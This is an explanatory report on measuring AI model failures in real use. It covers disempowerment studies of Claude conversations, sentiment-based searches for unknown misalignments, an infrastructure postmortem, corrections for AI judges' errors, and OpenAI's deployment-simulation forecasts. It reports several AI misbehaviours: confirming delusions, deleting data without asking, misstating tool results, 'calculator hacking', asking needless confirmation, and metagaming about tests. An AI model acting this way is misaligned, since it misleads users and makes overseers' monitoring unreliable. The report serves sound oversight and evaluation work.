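A developer that already has a problem in mind can ask AI judges to look for it. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, did this for "disempowerment", by which they mean that a conversation leaves someone with false beliefs, or with judgements or actions that don't reflect their own values. They looked for three warning signs:

- Reality distortion potential: the assistant may distort a user's beliefs, for example by confirming a delusion about a government plot.
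- Value judgement distortion potential: the user relies on the assistant to decide what is right or wrong, such as whether a partner is a bad person.
- Action distortion potential: the user hands over important personal decisions, for example by repeatedly asking for messages to send to a partner word for word.

The sample contained 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations that had little relevance, such as purely technical ones, or in which the user had malicious aims. A more capable model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each sign in the remaining conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe. Sharma and colleagues used Clio's methods to summarise and cluster the results.

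Severe reality distortion potential was the most common of the severe warning signs, at 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues calculate that at that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations. Warning signs were much more common in some subjects than others. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least one moderate or severe sign, compared with under 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations. The overall rate could therefore fall just because more programmers started using Claude.

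These are rates of *potential* harm. The researchers found signs that users had actually adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and had acted against their own values in 0.018%. Some users sent messages that Claude had drafted and then told it they regretted sending them. The true rates are probably higher, since the judges saw each conversation separately, and people who regret a message a week later may never mention it to Claude.

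The judges also made mistakes. In a comparison with human ratings, over 95% of Opus 4.5's ratings were within one level of the human's, but the scale has only four levels, so a judge that rates a moderate case as severe still counts as agreeing. With rates this low, even rare mistakes can change the totals considerably unless researchers correct for them. The initial filter also missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations. Clustering helped expose one kind of mistake, in which conversations were labeled as users treating Claude as their master when the users had actually ordered Claude to call *them* master.

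Sharma and colleagues also wanted to know whether the problem was growing. Because Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, they used over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe signs increased over the year, rising sharply around June 2025. It also increased within the riskiest subjects, so a change in what people talked about can't fully explain the trend. But people who rate conversations are not typical users, and the mix of people who do so may have changed. For example, as models make fewer simple mistakes, fewer people may complain about them, leaving personal conversations as a larger share of the total. The rise is a good reason to investigate further, but the data can't show that newer models caused it.

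### Looking for unknown failures

A search like this can count only problems that researchers have already defined. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a method that OpenAI has tried for finding others. AI judges look through past ChatGPT conversations for ones where the user's mood gets worse, then consider whether ChatGPT's behavior might be the cause. They explain what went wrong and quote evidence, and the system groups their findings by theme. OpenAI uses only conversations from people whose settings allow their data to be used to improve its models.

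Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain violations of OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave. In one, a user made an ambiguous request for an Excel macro to delete selected data. ChatGPT wrote code that deleted entire rows, without asking what the user meant or suggesting a backup. The user ran it, lost their data, and came back annoyed. A judge given only the code, without the user's complaint, might well have approved it.

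In another conversation, ChatGPT polished a message asking somebody for a gift card, although it had earlier warned the user against asking for money. Such requests are common in romance scams. The judge flagged the conversation only because the messages described the user as distressed, which Sheahan calls "a fortunate catch". The judge might have missed a scammer whose messages were cheerful.

OpenAI also compared three of its models as judges, using real conversations and examples written by human testers. GPT-5 did best, followed by the older o3 and then o1. The better judges found more of the failures without raising too many false alarms, and their severity scores, from 0 to 7, were closer to those of human experts. This is encouraging for future searches, but failures are rarer in ordinary traffic than in the test, so false alarms would make up a larger share of flagged conversations.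 Some of the replies in the test also came from GPT-5, and a judge may share the blind spots of the model it is checking.

Doubling the odds of finding a violation helps reviewers, but the method can still miss many violations. Suppose that users' moods worsen in one conversation out of ten, and that those conversations are twice as likely as the rest to contain a violation. They would account for only about 18% of the conversations with violations (0.2 ÷ 1.1). The real figure depends on how often moods worsen, which Sheahan does not give. The method is therefore better for discovering new kinds of failure than for estimating how many failures there are.

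The more serious weakness of searching for worsening moods is that it misses failures that make people happy. For example, it won't flag someone who is delighted that Claude has confirmed their belief in their divine mission. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update also pleased some users. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a higher share of thumbs-up ratings to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential than to conversations in general, even when the users showed signs of having adopted false beliefs. Ratings fell well below average only when users showed signs of having made judgements or taken actions that went against their own values, and those signs often included expressions of regret. A developer can reduce this problem by also having judges check a random sample of conversations.

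### Three faults at Anthropic

Sometimes the model itself hasn't changed, but the computers that run it have. In August and early September 2025, three separate faults made Claude's answers worse, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025):

- From 5 August, Anthropic's systems sent some requests for its Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer texts. This affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August a routine change in how the company distributed traffic made the problem worse, and at the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%.
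- On 25 August, a faulty configuration began to make some models choose very unlikely words or characters. An English speaker might see a Thai greeting in the middle of a reply, or a programmer might get code with obvious errors.
- At about the same time, new code exposed a hidden bug in the software that prepares models to run on Google's chips. The system sometimes dropped the most likely next word from consideration. An older workaround had been hiding the bug, and engineers removed it because they thought they had fixed the underlying cause.

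Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. It began investigating only in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. It fixed the misrouting on 4 September, 30 days after the fault began, and the fix took another two weeks to reach every platform. On 12 September, Anthropic announced in its public log of the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had found the causes and that Opus 3 was also affected.

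Anthropic's usual checks include benchmarks, safety evaluations and trials with small groups, but the evaluations did not pick up the decline that users were reporting. One reason was that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so it could still score well. Another was that the faults affected different platforms at different rates. While some requests were being sent to the wrong kind of server, about 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one request misrouted. Their later requests were likely to be misrouted too, so some people got much worse results that month while others noticed no change.

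Privacy rules also slowed the investigation. Engineers had limited access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback, so they often couldn't examine the replies users complained about. Anthropic promised more sensitive tests, continuous quality checks on the live service, and better tools for investigating complaints without weakening privacy. The continuous checks seem especially useful, because a test on a correctly configured server can't detect requests sent to the wrong one. Complaints are still necessary, and Anthropic asked users to keep sending them.

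### Conversations that developers leave out

Usage studies commonly exclude business customers. Tamkin and colleagues left out Claude's Team and Enterprise plans and all traffic through the API, the interface that other companies use to build products on a model. Anthropic runs Clio on some API traffic for safety investigations, but excludes certain customers, including trusted organisations whose contracts prevent it from keeping their data. The 2026 pilot with outside researchers also left out business customers, and its sample of Claude Code conversations came only from consumers who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models.

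There are good reasons for these exclusions, since a law firm may not be free to share its clients' secrets. But they hide much of what happens when companies turn models into products. A study of consumer conversations can't measure the failure rate of a debt-collection bot or a companionship app another company has built on the same model. The 0.076% rate from Sharma and colleagues, for instance, applies to consumers using Claude in one week of December, and a companionship app might have a very different rate. Opt-outs create another gap, because people who refuse to share their conversations may discuss more sensitive matters than those who agree. The developer can't check this without reading the conversations it has promised not to use.

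Even with full access to the conversations, a developer would miss some failures. Suppose a shop's chatbot tells a customer she has 60 days to return a coat, when the shop allows only 30. She thanks it and leaves. The conversation would show an AI judge only a clear answer and a satisfied customer. The shop discovers the mistake when she returns the coat on day 45, and may find that its own software had given the model an old copy of the returns policy. The developer has neither the current policy nor the record of the return.

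This is why deployers need to evaluate their own systems. They can compare replies with their records, follow the same customer over several visits, and see what happened afterwards. They may still struggle to trace a fault, because a single request can pass through the deployer's app, a cloud service, a search tool and the developer's model, each with separate logs. Rao and colleagues list logging across such distributed infrastructure as one difficulty of monitoring. A deployer also sees only its own part of a wider problem. A company using the Claude API in late August 2025 might have found Thai characters in an English reply, but it could not have told from its own logs whether other customers were getting them too.

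## How can failure rates be measured over time?

A developer or deployer that has found a kind of failure will usually want to know how common it is and whether a fix has made it rarer. Serious failures can be so rare that counting them takes a huge sample. AI judges make it practical to check that many outputs, but their false alarms can easily outnumber the real failures. Comparing one month with another is harder still, because the users and the judges may have changed as well as the model.

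### What a clean sample shows

Suppose reviewers read n conversations and find no failures. If the true failure rate is p and the conversations are independent, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n for small p, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

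By the rule of three, if a test of n conversations finds no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. A test of 5,000 conversations with no failures therefore rules out only failure rates above 0.06%. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 conversations with no failures. If one failure turns up, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, so ruling out the same rate takes about 470,000 conversations in total, with no second failure.

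The conversations also have to be independent. If 300,000 conversations come from 3,000 people, and the failure happens only to people with certain habits, the sample may provide little more information than 3,000 independent conversations. Running the same 300 test prompts 1,000 times each has a similar problem. For real traffic, a simple remedy is to sample one conversation from each of many randomly chosen users.

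The rule also assumes that reviewers recognise every failure. A judge that catches 90% of failures would need to check about 333,000 conversations without finding a failure to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, and a judge that catches 20% would need to check 1.5 million. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied AI judges that check agents handling transactions for real customers. It found that one judge caught only about a fifth of the known failure patterns, and in one case flagged nothing. It concludes that a near-zero flag rate from such a judge provides almost no information about the true failure rate.

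Small counts also vary a lot by chance. Suppose the true failure rate stays at 1 in 100,000 and a company checks a million conversations a month with a perfect judge. It will find 10 failures a month on average, but about one month in twelve will have 15 or more. A rise from 10 to 15 is therefore weak evidence that anything has changed.

### Correcting for a judge's mistakes

A judge's sensitivity is the share of real failures that it flags, and its specificity is the share of acceptable conversations that it does not flag. Suppose a judge with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity checks a million conversations, 0.1% of which contain a failure.

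| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Acceptable conversations | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

Only 900 of the 10,890 flags are correct, so the judge's precision is about 8%. A company that used the share of flagged conversations as its failure rate would report 1.09%, about eleven times the true rate.

If the company knows how often the judge makes each kind of mistake, it can work backwards from the apparent rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the correction by adding up the correct flags and the false ones:

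apparent rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (apparent rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is (0.01089 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.00089 / 0.89, or 0.1%. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes using it for AI judges, with sensitivity and specificity estimated from a calibration set of examples that people have labelled.

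For rare failures, the corrected figure is very sensitive to small errors in the specificity. Suppose the judge's specificity is 99% on the calibration set but really 98.9%. The judge then raises 10,989 false alarms, and the apparent rate is 1.189%. If the company still puts 99% into the formula, it gets 0.00189 / 0.89, or 0.21%, so an error of a tenth of a percentage point in the specificity has doubled its estimate. An error in the other direction can produce a negative failure rate.

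Estimating a judge's specificity to within a tenth of a percentage point when it is about 99% takes around 38,000 conversations that people have confirmed as acceptable, and calibration sets are often far smaller. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether points raised by different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. In a calibration set of 164 pairs, the model correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. With only 94 dissimilar pairs, the true specificity could plausibly be anywhere from about 91% to 99%. The researchers properly accounted for this uncertainty by recalculating the corrected rate 10,000 times with randomly varied values for the judge's accuracy and reporting the range of results. A calibration set of this size would be far too small to measure a failure that occurs in one conversation out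 of 1,000.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction also becomes unstable when the judge is poor. If sensitivity and specificity are both 60%, the formula divides by 0.2, which multiplies any error in the numerator by five. The same paper notes that using one calibration set for several models assumes that the judge makes mistakes at the same rate on all of them. A newer model's failures may be subtler, and the judge may miss more of them.

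For rare failures, it is often better to have people check part of the judge's work. In the example above, they could read 1,000 randomly chosen flagged conversations and would find about 83 real failures, which implies roughly 700 to 1,100 among all the flagged conversations. They would also need to read unflagged conversations to look for failures the judge missed. If they read 10,000 and found none, the rule of three would put the total missed below about 300. This takes far less reading than a calibration set of 38,000 and does not depend on the judge's specificity, but it assumes the human reviewers are right.

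### Messages, conversations or users?

The same failures can give very different rates depending on whether the company divides them by users, conversations or messages. Suppose 1,000 people have 10,000 conversations in a week, containing 100,000 messages, and 50 of those people each get one dangerous reply. The failure rate is 5% of users, 0.5% of conversations or 0.05% of messages. If people start writing twice as many messages per conversation, the rate per message halves even though the same number of people get a dangerous reply.

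A rate per user is best for judging how many people a problem reaches, while a rate per message is more useful for estimating how much work a filter will have to do. The judge's sensitivity and specificity must be measured in the same unit as the rate they correct. *Catching One in Five* estimates that a flag rate of 10% could mean a true rate of 29% to 56%. It describes this as a rough guide because the calculation mixes units, combining the judge's success at finding patterns of failure with a rate per turn of conversation.

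OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, published on 27 October 2025, estimates rates for both users and messages. Multiplying the user rates by The Decoder's figure of about 800 million weekly users gives the implied number of people.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Implied number of people | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
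| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* converts the shares of users into numbers of people. The groups overlap, so adding them together would count some people twice. The two figures for suicide also differ slightly in scope, as the share of users includes only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. Multiplying the weekly figure of 1.2 million by four wouldn't give a reliable monthly total, because some of the same people may appear every week. The total over four weeks could be anywhere from 1.2 million to 4.8 million.

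OpenAI's system looks for possible signs of illness, so these figures are not counts of people who are ill. The company warns that it has to accept some false positives to catch a useful share of the real cases. It doesn't publish the system's sensitivity or specificity, so outsiders cannot apply the correction. If the system wrongly flagged one unaffected user in 2,000, false alarms would account for about 70% of the psychosis and mania figure. The estimates are good evidence that such conversations are a small share of the total but still involve a great many people on a service this large, and much weaker evidence of exactly how many people are involved.

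OpenAI also estimated that its latest model had cut responses that fell short of its standards by 65% for mental health and suicide and by about 80% for emotional reliance. It did not say how common such responses had been before, so nobody can convert these reductions into a number of bad responses. Responses are also difficult to judge, and clinicians who rated them as desirable or undesirable agreed only 71% to 77% of the time.

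*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) applies the 0.15% figure for suicide to American users of all the main chatbots and scales the result to monthly conversations. This assumes that people use rival chatbots the same way they use ChatGPT. Any error in that assumption now affects the total more, because OpenAI's share of users fell from around 80% to around 60% during 2024 and 2025.

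OpenAI has not updated the prevalence estimates in its main follow-ups. *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) puts weekly users at more than 900 million. At the old rates, that would mean at least 630,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania, but the rates may have changed. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) reports better results in tests and explains that some risks become visible only across several conversations. A judge that reads each conversation separately would miss users with such risks.

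Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* describes more recent results. In simulated conversations about self-harm, OpenAI's newer models followed the company's safety policies in about 99% of replies, compared with 86% for an earlier model. These tests don't measure how often the models follow the policies in ordinary use.

### What changed: the model, the users or the measurement?

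When a failure rate rises or falls, the model, its users, or the company's method of measuring failures may have changed, and each possibility requires a different check.

To find out whether the model has changed, evaluators can run the same prompts on the old and new versions and have the same judge score the replies without knowing which version wrote them. To account for changes in users, they can calculate the failure rate separately for each subject or group, then combine the rates using fixed weights. For example, a model might fail in 8% of conversations about relationships and 1% of conversations about programming. If programming grows from half of the conversations one month to three-quarters the next, the overall rate falls from 4.5% to 2.75% even though the model hasn't improved. Weighting the two subjects equally in both months would give 4.5% each time.

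Changing the judge, its instructions, or the sampling method can also create a false trend. According to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Data* (2026), a research paper by OpenAI and Harvard put information-seeking at 24% of ChatGPT use by mid-2025, while OpenAI's later Signals series gives 18.3% for June 2025. Both used the same instructions to classify messages, but the paper sampled one message from each conversation, while Signals samples messages directly, which gives long conversations more weight. That may explain part of the gap. Joining the two series would show a sudden drop in information-seeking that may never have happened. When OpenAI enlarged the monthly Signals sample, it revised the figures for earlier months to match, which kept the series consistent.

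Human reviewers can cause the same problem. Suppose a lenient reviewer scores all of a chatbot's answers in March. By June the chatbot has improved by 10 points, but a strict reviewer, who always scores 20 points lower than the first, now scores half of its answers. The average score is the same in both months, despite the improvement.

| | Lenient reviewer | Strict reviewer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
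| March | 80 | — | 80 |
| June | 90 | 70 | 80 |

The chatbot improved even though the average hasn't moved. The company can tell because both reviewers scored similar conversations in June, which lets it measure the 20-point gap between them. From the average alone, it might conclude that months of engineering achieved nothing. If the strict reviewer had completely replaced the lenient one, the average would have fallen to 70, and the company would have needed the new reviewer to rescore old conversations to separate the change in reviewer from a change in the chatbot.

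### An AI interviewer and its reviewers

In *Reliability of AI Agents*, Zhang and Esposito (2026) studied an agent called Zara from March to August 2026. micro1, a company that recruits people for AI training and other remote work, uses Zara to interview job candidates by live video. Zara conducted roughly 32,000 to 91,000 interviews a week. Reviewers watched 2,611 recordings, in 14 batches about a fortnight apart, and scored each recording on nine groups of features, such as the structure of the conversation, delays and sound quality. The average of the nine scores formed an index. Reviewers also marked critical failures, such as lost data or badly mismatched sound and video, and gave an overall impression out of ten.

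Reviewer A scored recordings in every batch, working alone until reviewer B joined on 21 May and began scoring about half of each batch. A third reviewer scored 47 recordings in a single batch. On the same batches, B's index scores were 0.79 standard deviations lower than A's, a large gap relative to how much scores typically vary. The batch a recording came from explained only 1.4% of the variation in scores, but batch and reviewer together explained 16.2%.

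Reviewer B's arrival hid the agent's improvement almost completely. The raw average rose by just 0.002 standard deviations a month, which is indistinguishable from no change. After Zhang and Esposito adjusted for differences between the reviewers, the index rose by about 0.10 a month. When they also smoothed out random variation between batches, the total rise between the end of March and 10 August was 0.53. A's scores alone showed a similar rise, so the result doesn't depend on the adjustment. However, it still assumes that A's standards stayed the same, which Zhang and Esposito could not test.

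A single correction for strictness would not have been enough, because the difference between A and B depended on the type of problem. B was much stricter than A about delays, where a reviewer has to decide how long is too long, but almost as generous about conversation structure. B also marked fewer critical failures, 2.0% of recordings against A's 5.0%. While the index improved, the adjusted rate of critical failures rose from 2.8% to a peak of 6.3% in May before falling to 2.5% in August, so a firm that followed only the index would have missed the worst period for candidates. Some of these critical failures may have been faults in the recordings, because a bug could overwrite the first part of an interview when a candidate reconnected.

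### Changes that no release explains

During the study, Micro1 released three updates that affected Zara's behaviour, on 12 April, 16 July and 29 July. The index rose by 0.20 standard deviations around the first and 0.12 around the third, but its largest shift, 0.34, came between 21 May and 1 June, more than five weeks from any release. Zhang and Esposito suggest that engineers may have changed something the release log did not cover, or that the supplier may have updated the underlying model without changing its name. The candidates may also have been different, as software jobs had grown from 17% of interviews in March to 27% in May. It is not possible to tell from the data which explanation is right.

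Zhang and Esposito used these unexplained movements to estimate how long an evaluation stays useful. They assume that the agent's true reliability shifts by a random amount each week, with variance q. If P is the variance of the estimate just after the last batch, the uncertainty h weeks later is √(P + qh). Outside the changes around releases, a typical week's movement was 0.086 standard deviations, so q is the square of that, about 0.0074. Their other figures imply that P is about 0.003. After five weeks the uncertainty is √(0.003 + 5 × 0.0074), or 0.2, which is about as large as the change around the April release. By then, micro1 could no longer have used its last evaluation to tell whether a change of that size had happened.

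The five-week estimate is rough. Its 95% interval runs from one week to 21, and almost all of the unexplained movement in the index came from the one jump in late May. Without that jump, the data are consistent with no movement between releases. The method is more useful to other companies than the estimate, which depends on this agent and these few months.

### Support tickets and the question of cause

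Zhang and Esposito also checked whether candidates' experience had improved, because the reviewers' scores would mean little if it had not. They compared support tickets about interviews with tickets about technical problems, which the same users file through the same system. From May to mid-September, interview tickets fell by about 10% a month relative to technical ones. In absolute terms, interview tickets stayed roughly level while technical tickets increased and the number of interviews about doubled. Tickets per interview fell by about 7% a month.

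This supports the claim that the agent improved, since the tickets did not pass through the reviewers. But only some unhappy candidates complain, and later candidates may have been more or less willing to complain than earlier ones. Both measures also moved steadily in one direction for most of the period, so their shared trend could have another cause.

Zhang and Esposito do not claim that the evaluation programme caused the improvement. Micro1 evaluated the agent throughout, so there was no unevaluated version to compare it with, and the amount of evaluation never varied independently of the agent's problems. Engineers never mentioned a reviewer's finding in their notes on code changes. Changes were no more common in the week after a batch of reviews than expected by chance, although this test was too weak to rule out an effect. A log of which finding led to which repair would have provided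 much better evidence, and any company can start one when it begins evaluating.

### When to repeat an evaluation

An old result needs checking whenever something it depended on has changed. The evidence above suggests some practical rules:

- After a planned change to the model, its instructions or its tools, score a batch from just before and one from just after, with the same reviewers. Look at serious failures separately from the average.
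- When new kinds of users arrive, recalculate the old results with the new mix of users. If the old sample contained nobody like the new users, collect a new one.
- Before changing a judge, a scoring guide or a sampling method, run the old and new versions side by side on the same conversations. Treat a new version of an AI judge as a new reviewer.
- When complaints rise but scores stay level, have people read whole conversations. In a test version of Zara, reviewers' overall impression fell from 8.5 to 3.9 out of ten while the detailed scores barely moved, so the checklist had evidently left out whatever was wrong.
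- If the supplier can update a model without notice, or staff can change settings without logging them, repeat the evaluation on a schedule even when nothing seems to have happened.

Zhang and Esposito derive that the best interval between evaluations is approximately √(2c/κq) weeks, where c is the cost of evaluating a batch, κ is the weekly cost of uncertainty about the agent's condition, and q is the drift variance described earlier. If q is four times as high, the company should evaluate twice as often. A new system has no drift estimate, so it makes sense to start with frequent batches and space them out if the results prove stable. The formula assumes that the company can act on what it learns. Micro1's reviewers produced findings about every two weeks, but the company changed the agent in production only three times in five months, so more frequent reviews might have helped candidates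 little unless repairs had also become faster.

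## Can past usage predict how a new model will behave after release?

A developer who measures failures in live traffic learns how common a failure is only after users have run into it. OpenAI has tried to forecast failure rates before release by replaying old conversations with the new model, a method it calls deployment simulation. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) explains the method and compares its forecasts with how several ChatGPT models later behaved.

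### How deployment simulation works

The method has seven steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and remove identifying details.
2. Cut each conversation off just after the chosen message, so that the old model's reply and everything after it disappear.
3. Have the unreleased model write the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to the real product.
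4. Use AI to search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking, and add any that turn up to the list.
5. Freeze the graders, the instructions that tell an AI judge how to recognise each kind of misbehaviour.
6. Grade the replies. The share that contain a given misbehaviour is the forecast of its rate after release.
7. If the company releases the model, run the same graders on real conversations with it and compare the results with the forecast.

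Suppose someone asked ChatGPT about a dispute with their landlord, and their third message asked whether they could stop paying rent. OpenAI would keep the conversation up to that message and have the new model answer it. If the new model invented a law in 20 of 100,000 replies to such randomly chosen messages, OpenAI would forecast the same rate after release.

OpenAI's standard pre-release test for disallowed content, Challenging Prompts, also uses real messages, but only ones that led earlier models to misbehave. It can show whether a new model handles hard cases better, but its scores are a poor guide to how often the model will fail in ordinary use. A random sample of real messages gives a direct estimate of that rate and can also reveal failures that nobody thought to test for.

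### The forecasts for GPT-5.4

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All four were "Thinking" models, which write out their step-by-step reasoning (a chain of thought) before they answer. The researchers tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment or unsafe help with self-harm, and most of the others were kinds of dishonesty, such as inventing search results.

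The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective, so the researchers could in principle have adjusted their method to suit the known results. For GPT-5.4, they registered their forecasts, hypotheses and scoring rules on a public site on 6 March 2026, which they say was before the model's release. After the release they made the simulation more realistic, and they registered new forecasts on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at the real rates until the next day, so the final forecasts were blind to the outcomes even though they were made after release.

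The table gives six of the 20 forecasts, as rates per 100,000 replies. In the first three rows the forecast was closer to the real rate than GPT-5.2's old rate was, and in the last three it was further away.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
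| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Stating facts that its own reasoning contradicts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The worst forecast error for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses the web browser tool to do sums while behaving as though it had run a search. The simulation predicted a large fall in this behaviour, but it became about three times as common, and the real rate was 21 times the forecast.

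### Did the forecasts beat simpler methods?

The simulation's best result was in predicting whether disallowed-content rates would rise or fall. Among rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, it predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 of 13 (54%) for Challenging Prompts.

The set of cases is small, and only four concern GPT-5.4. Three of the six errors by Challenging Prompts were about extremist content, where the test found no failures in any of the models and OpenAI counted each tie as a wrong answer. Counting ties as errors is defensible, because a test that can't detect a change is not much use to a developer, but much of the gap between the two methods comes from this one insensitive test. Without the extremism cases, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 and Challenging Prompts in 7. When smaller changes are included,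 the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16. A developer doesn't know before a release which rates will change a lot, so the simulation's 92% accuracy on large changes overstates how reliable a typical forecast is.

The forecasts of exact rates were often fairly close. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of 1.5 times, so for a true rate of 10 per 100,000 a typical forecast would be about 15 or 6.7. The largest errors were roughly ten times as big. Forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but a forecaster who assumed that nothing would change would probably also get a high correlation, because some kinds of misbehaviour are far more common than others in every model.

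That assumption proved hard to beat. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer than the previous model's rate in 11 of 20 categories, but it was no better overall. The researchers had chosen a scoring rule in advance. If K out of N real replies contain a failure and the forecast rate is p, the penalty is

−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

Under this rule, a forecast gets a large penalty if it made the observed number of failures very unlikely, for example by giving a tiny rate to something that then happened often. The simulation's average penalty was slightly higher than the previous rate's. A few common behaviours largely determined this result, and leaving out the row on facts that the model's own reasoning contradicts would have reversed it.

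The simulation was more useful where behaviour had changed more. It predicted the new rate more accurately than the previous rate did in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. This makes sense because the previous rate is already a good prediction when little has changed, and the simulation adds errors of its own. A developer could reasonably start from the previous rate and investigate when the simulation predicts a large change.

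The simulation also estimated GPT-5.4's exact rates more accurately than Challenging Prompts did, but the strength of the evidence depends on the version of the forecasts. The improvement was not significant in the 6 March forecasts (p = 0.13) but was in the 20 April forecasts (p = 0.006). After seeing the outcomes, however, the researchers found a mistake that had made Challenging Prompts look worse than it was. Correcting it weakened the April result to p = 0.047, which they say should not count as confirmation of their hypothesis.

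### Finding failures that nobody was tracking

The simulation failed to predict the rate of calculator hacking in GPT-5.4, but it did well at discovering the behaviour. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that an automated search of that model's simulated replies would have revealed it before release. They knew of no other significant new kind of misalignment in ChatGPT traffic across these releases.

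The search of real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new type of misalignment. From a sample of 700,000, the researchers conclude that no new type occurred more often than about once in 35,000 replies. This assumes that the search detects every new type that appears at least ten times. The main evidence for that so far is calculator hacking, which is limited evidence because it is a single, fairly common behaviour found in hindsight.

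### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the simulated environment differs from the real product, or because users of the new model send different messages from users of the old one. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues ran a second simulation after the release, in which GPT-5.4 answered messages from its own real conversations. Since the model and the messages now matched those in real use, any gap between the simulated and real rates, apart from chance, had to come from the environment. The difference between this simulation and the original forecast showed the effect of changes in the messages.

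The environment caused most of the largest errors. Without its effect, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was that the software generating replies differed from the software behind ChatGPT, and they have since fixed this. OpenAI calls the finding good news because it can improve its own software more easily than it can predict what users will type.

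Changes in users' messages may have a larger effect in other releases. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 came out a few months apart and did broadly the same job, so their users had little reason to behave differently. Even so, the failure rate in the typical category varied more while a single model was in use than from one model to the next. OpenAI's changes to its standing instructions may explain some of that variation. The researchers sampled from a long period to get broad coverage, but they now suspect the most recent conversations would give better forecasts.

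OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) also cancels out part of the environment error by comparing a simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol with a simulation of the older GPT-5.5 instead of with GPT-5.5's real rates. If the environment makes both models look 20% worse than they are, the ratio between them is still right. But this does not help if the environment affects the two models differently, for example because only one of them tends to misuse a tool that the simulation handles badly.

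### Do models notice that they are being tested?

Replaying real conversations could also reduce evaluation awareness. To measure this awareness in GPT-5.2, Williams and colleagues gave complete conversations to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each was a test. They also used AI monitors to search the model's reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment, and for "metagaming", or reasoning about how it will be graded or overseen.

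The separate copy labelled between 98.9% and 100% of conversations from standard tests as tests, compared with only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. The standard tests often contained obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called solution.py. In the real conversations it mislabelled as tests, the user was often doing schoolwork or casually trying out the model's abilities.

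Metagaming appeared in 62% to 76% of the samples from two groups of alignment tests, but in only 0.12% of real conversations. Explicit statements about an alignment test appeared in 1.2% to 26.8% of the alignment samples and 0.018% of real conversations. On all three measures, the rate in simulated conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the real rate.

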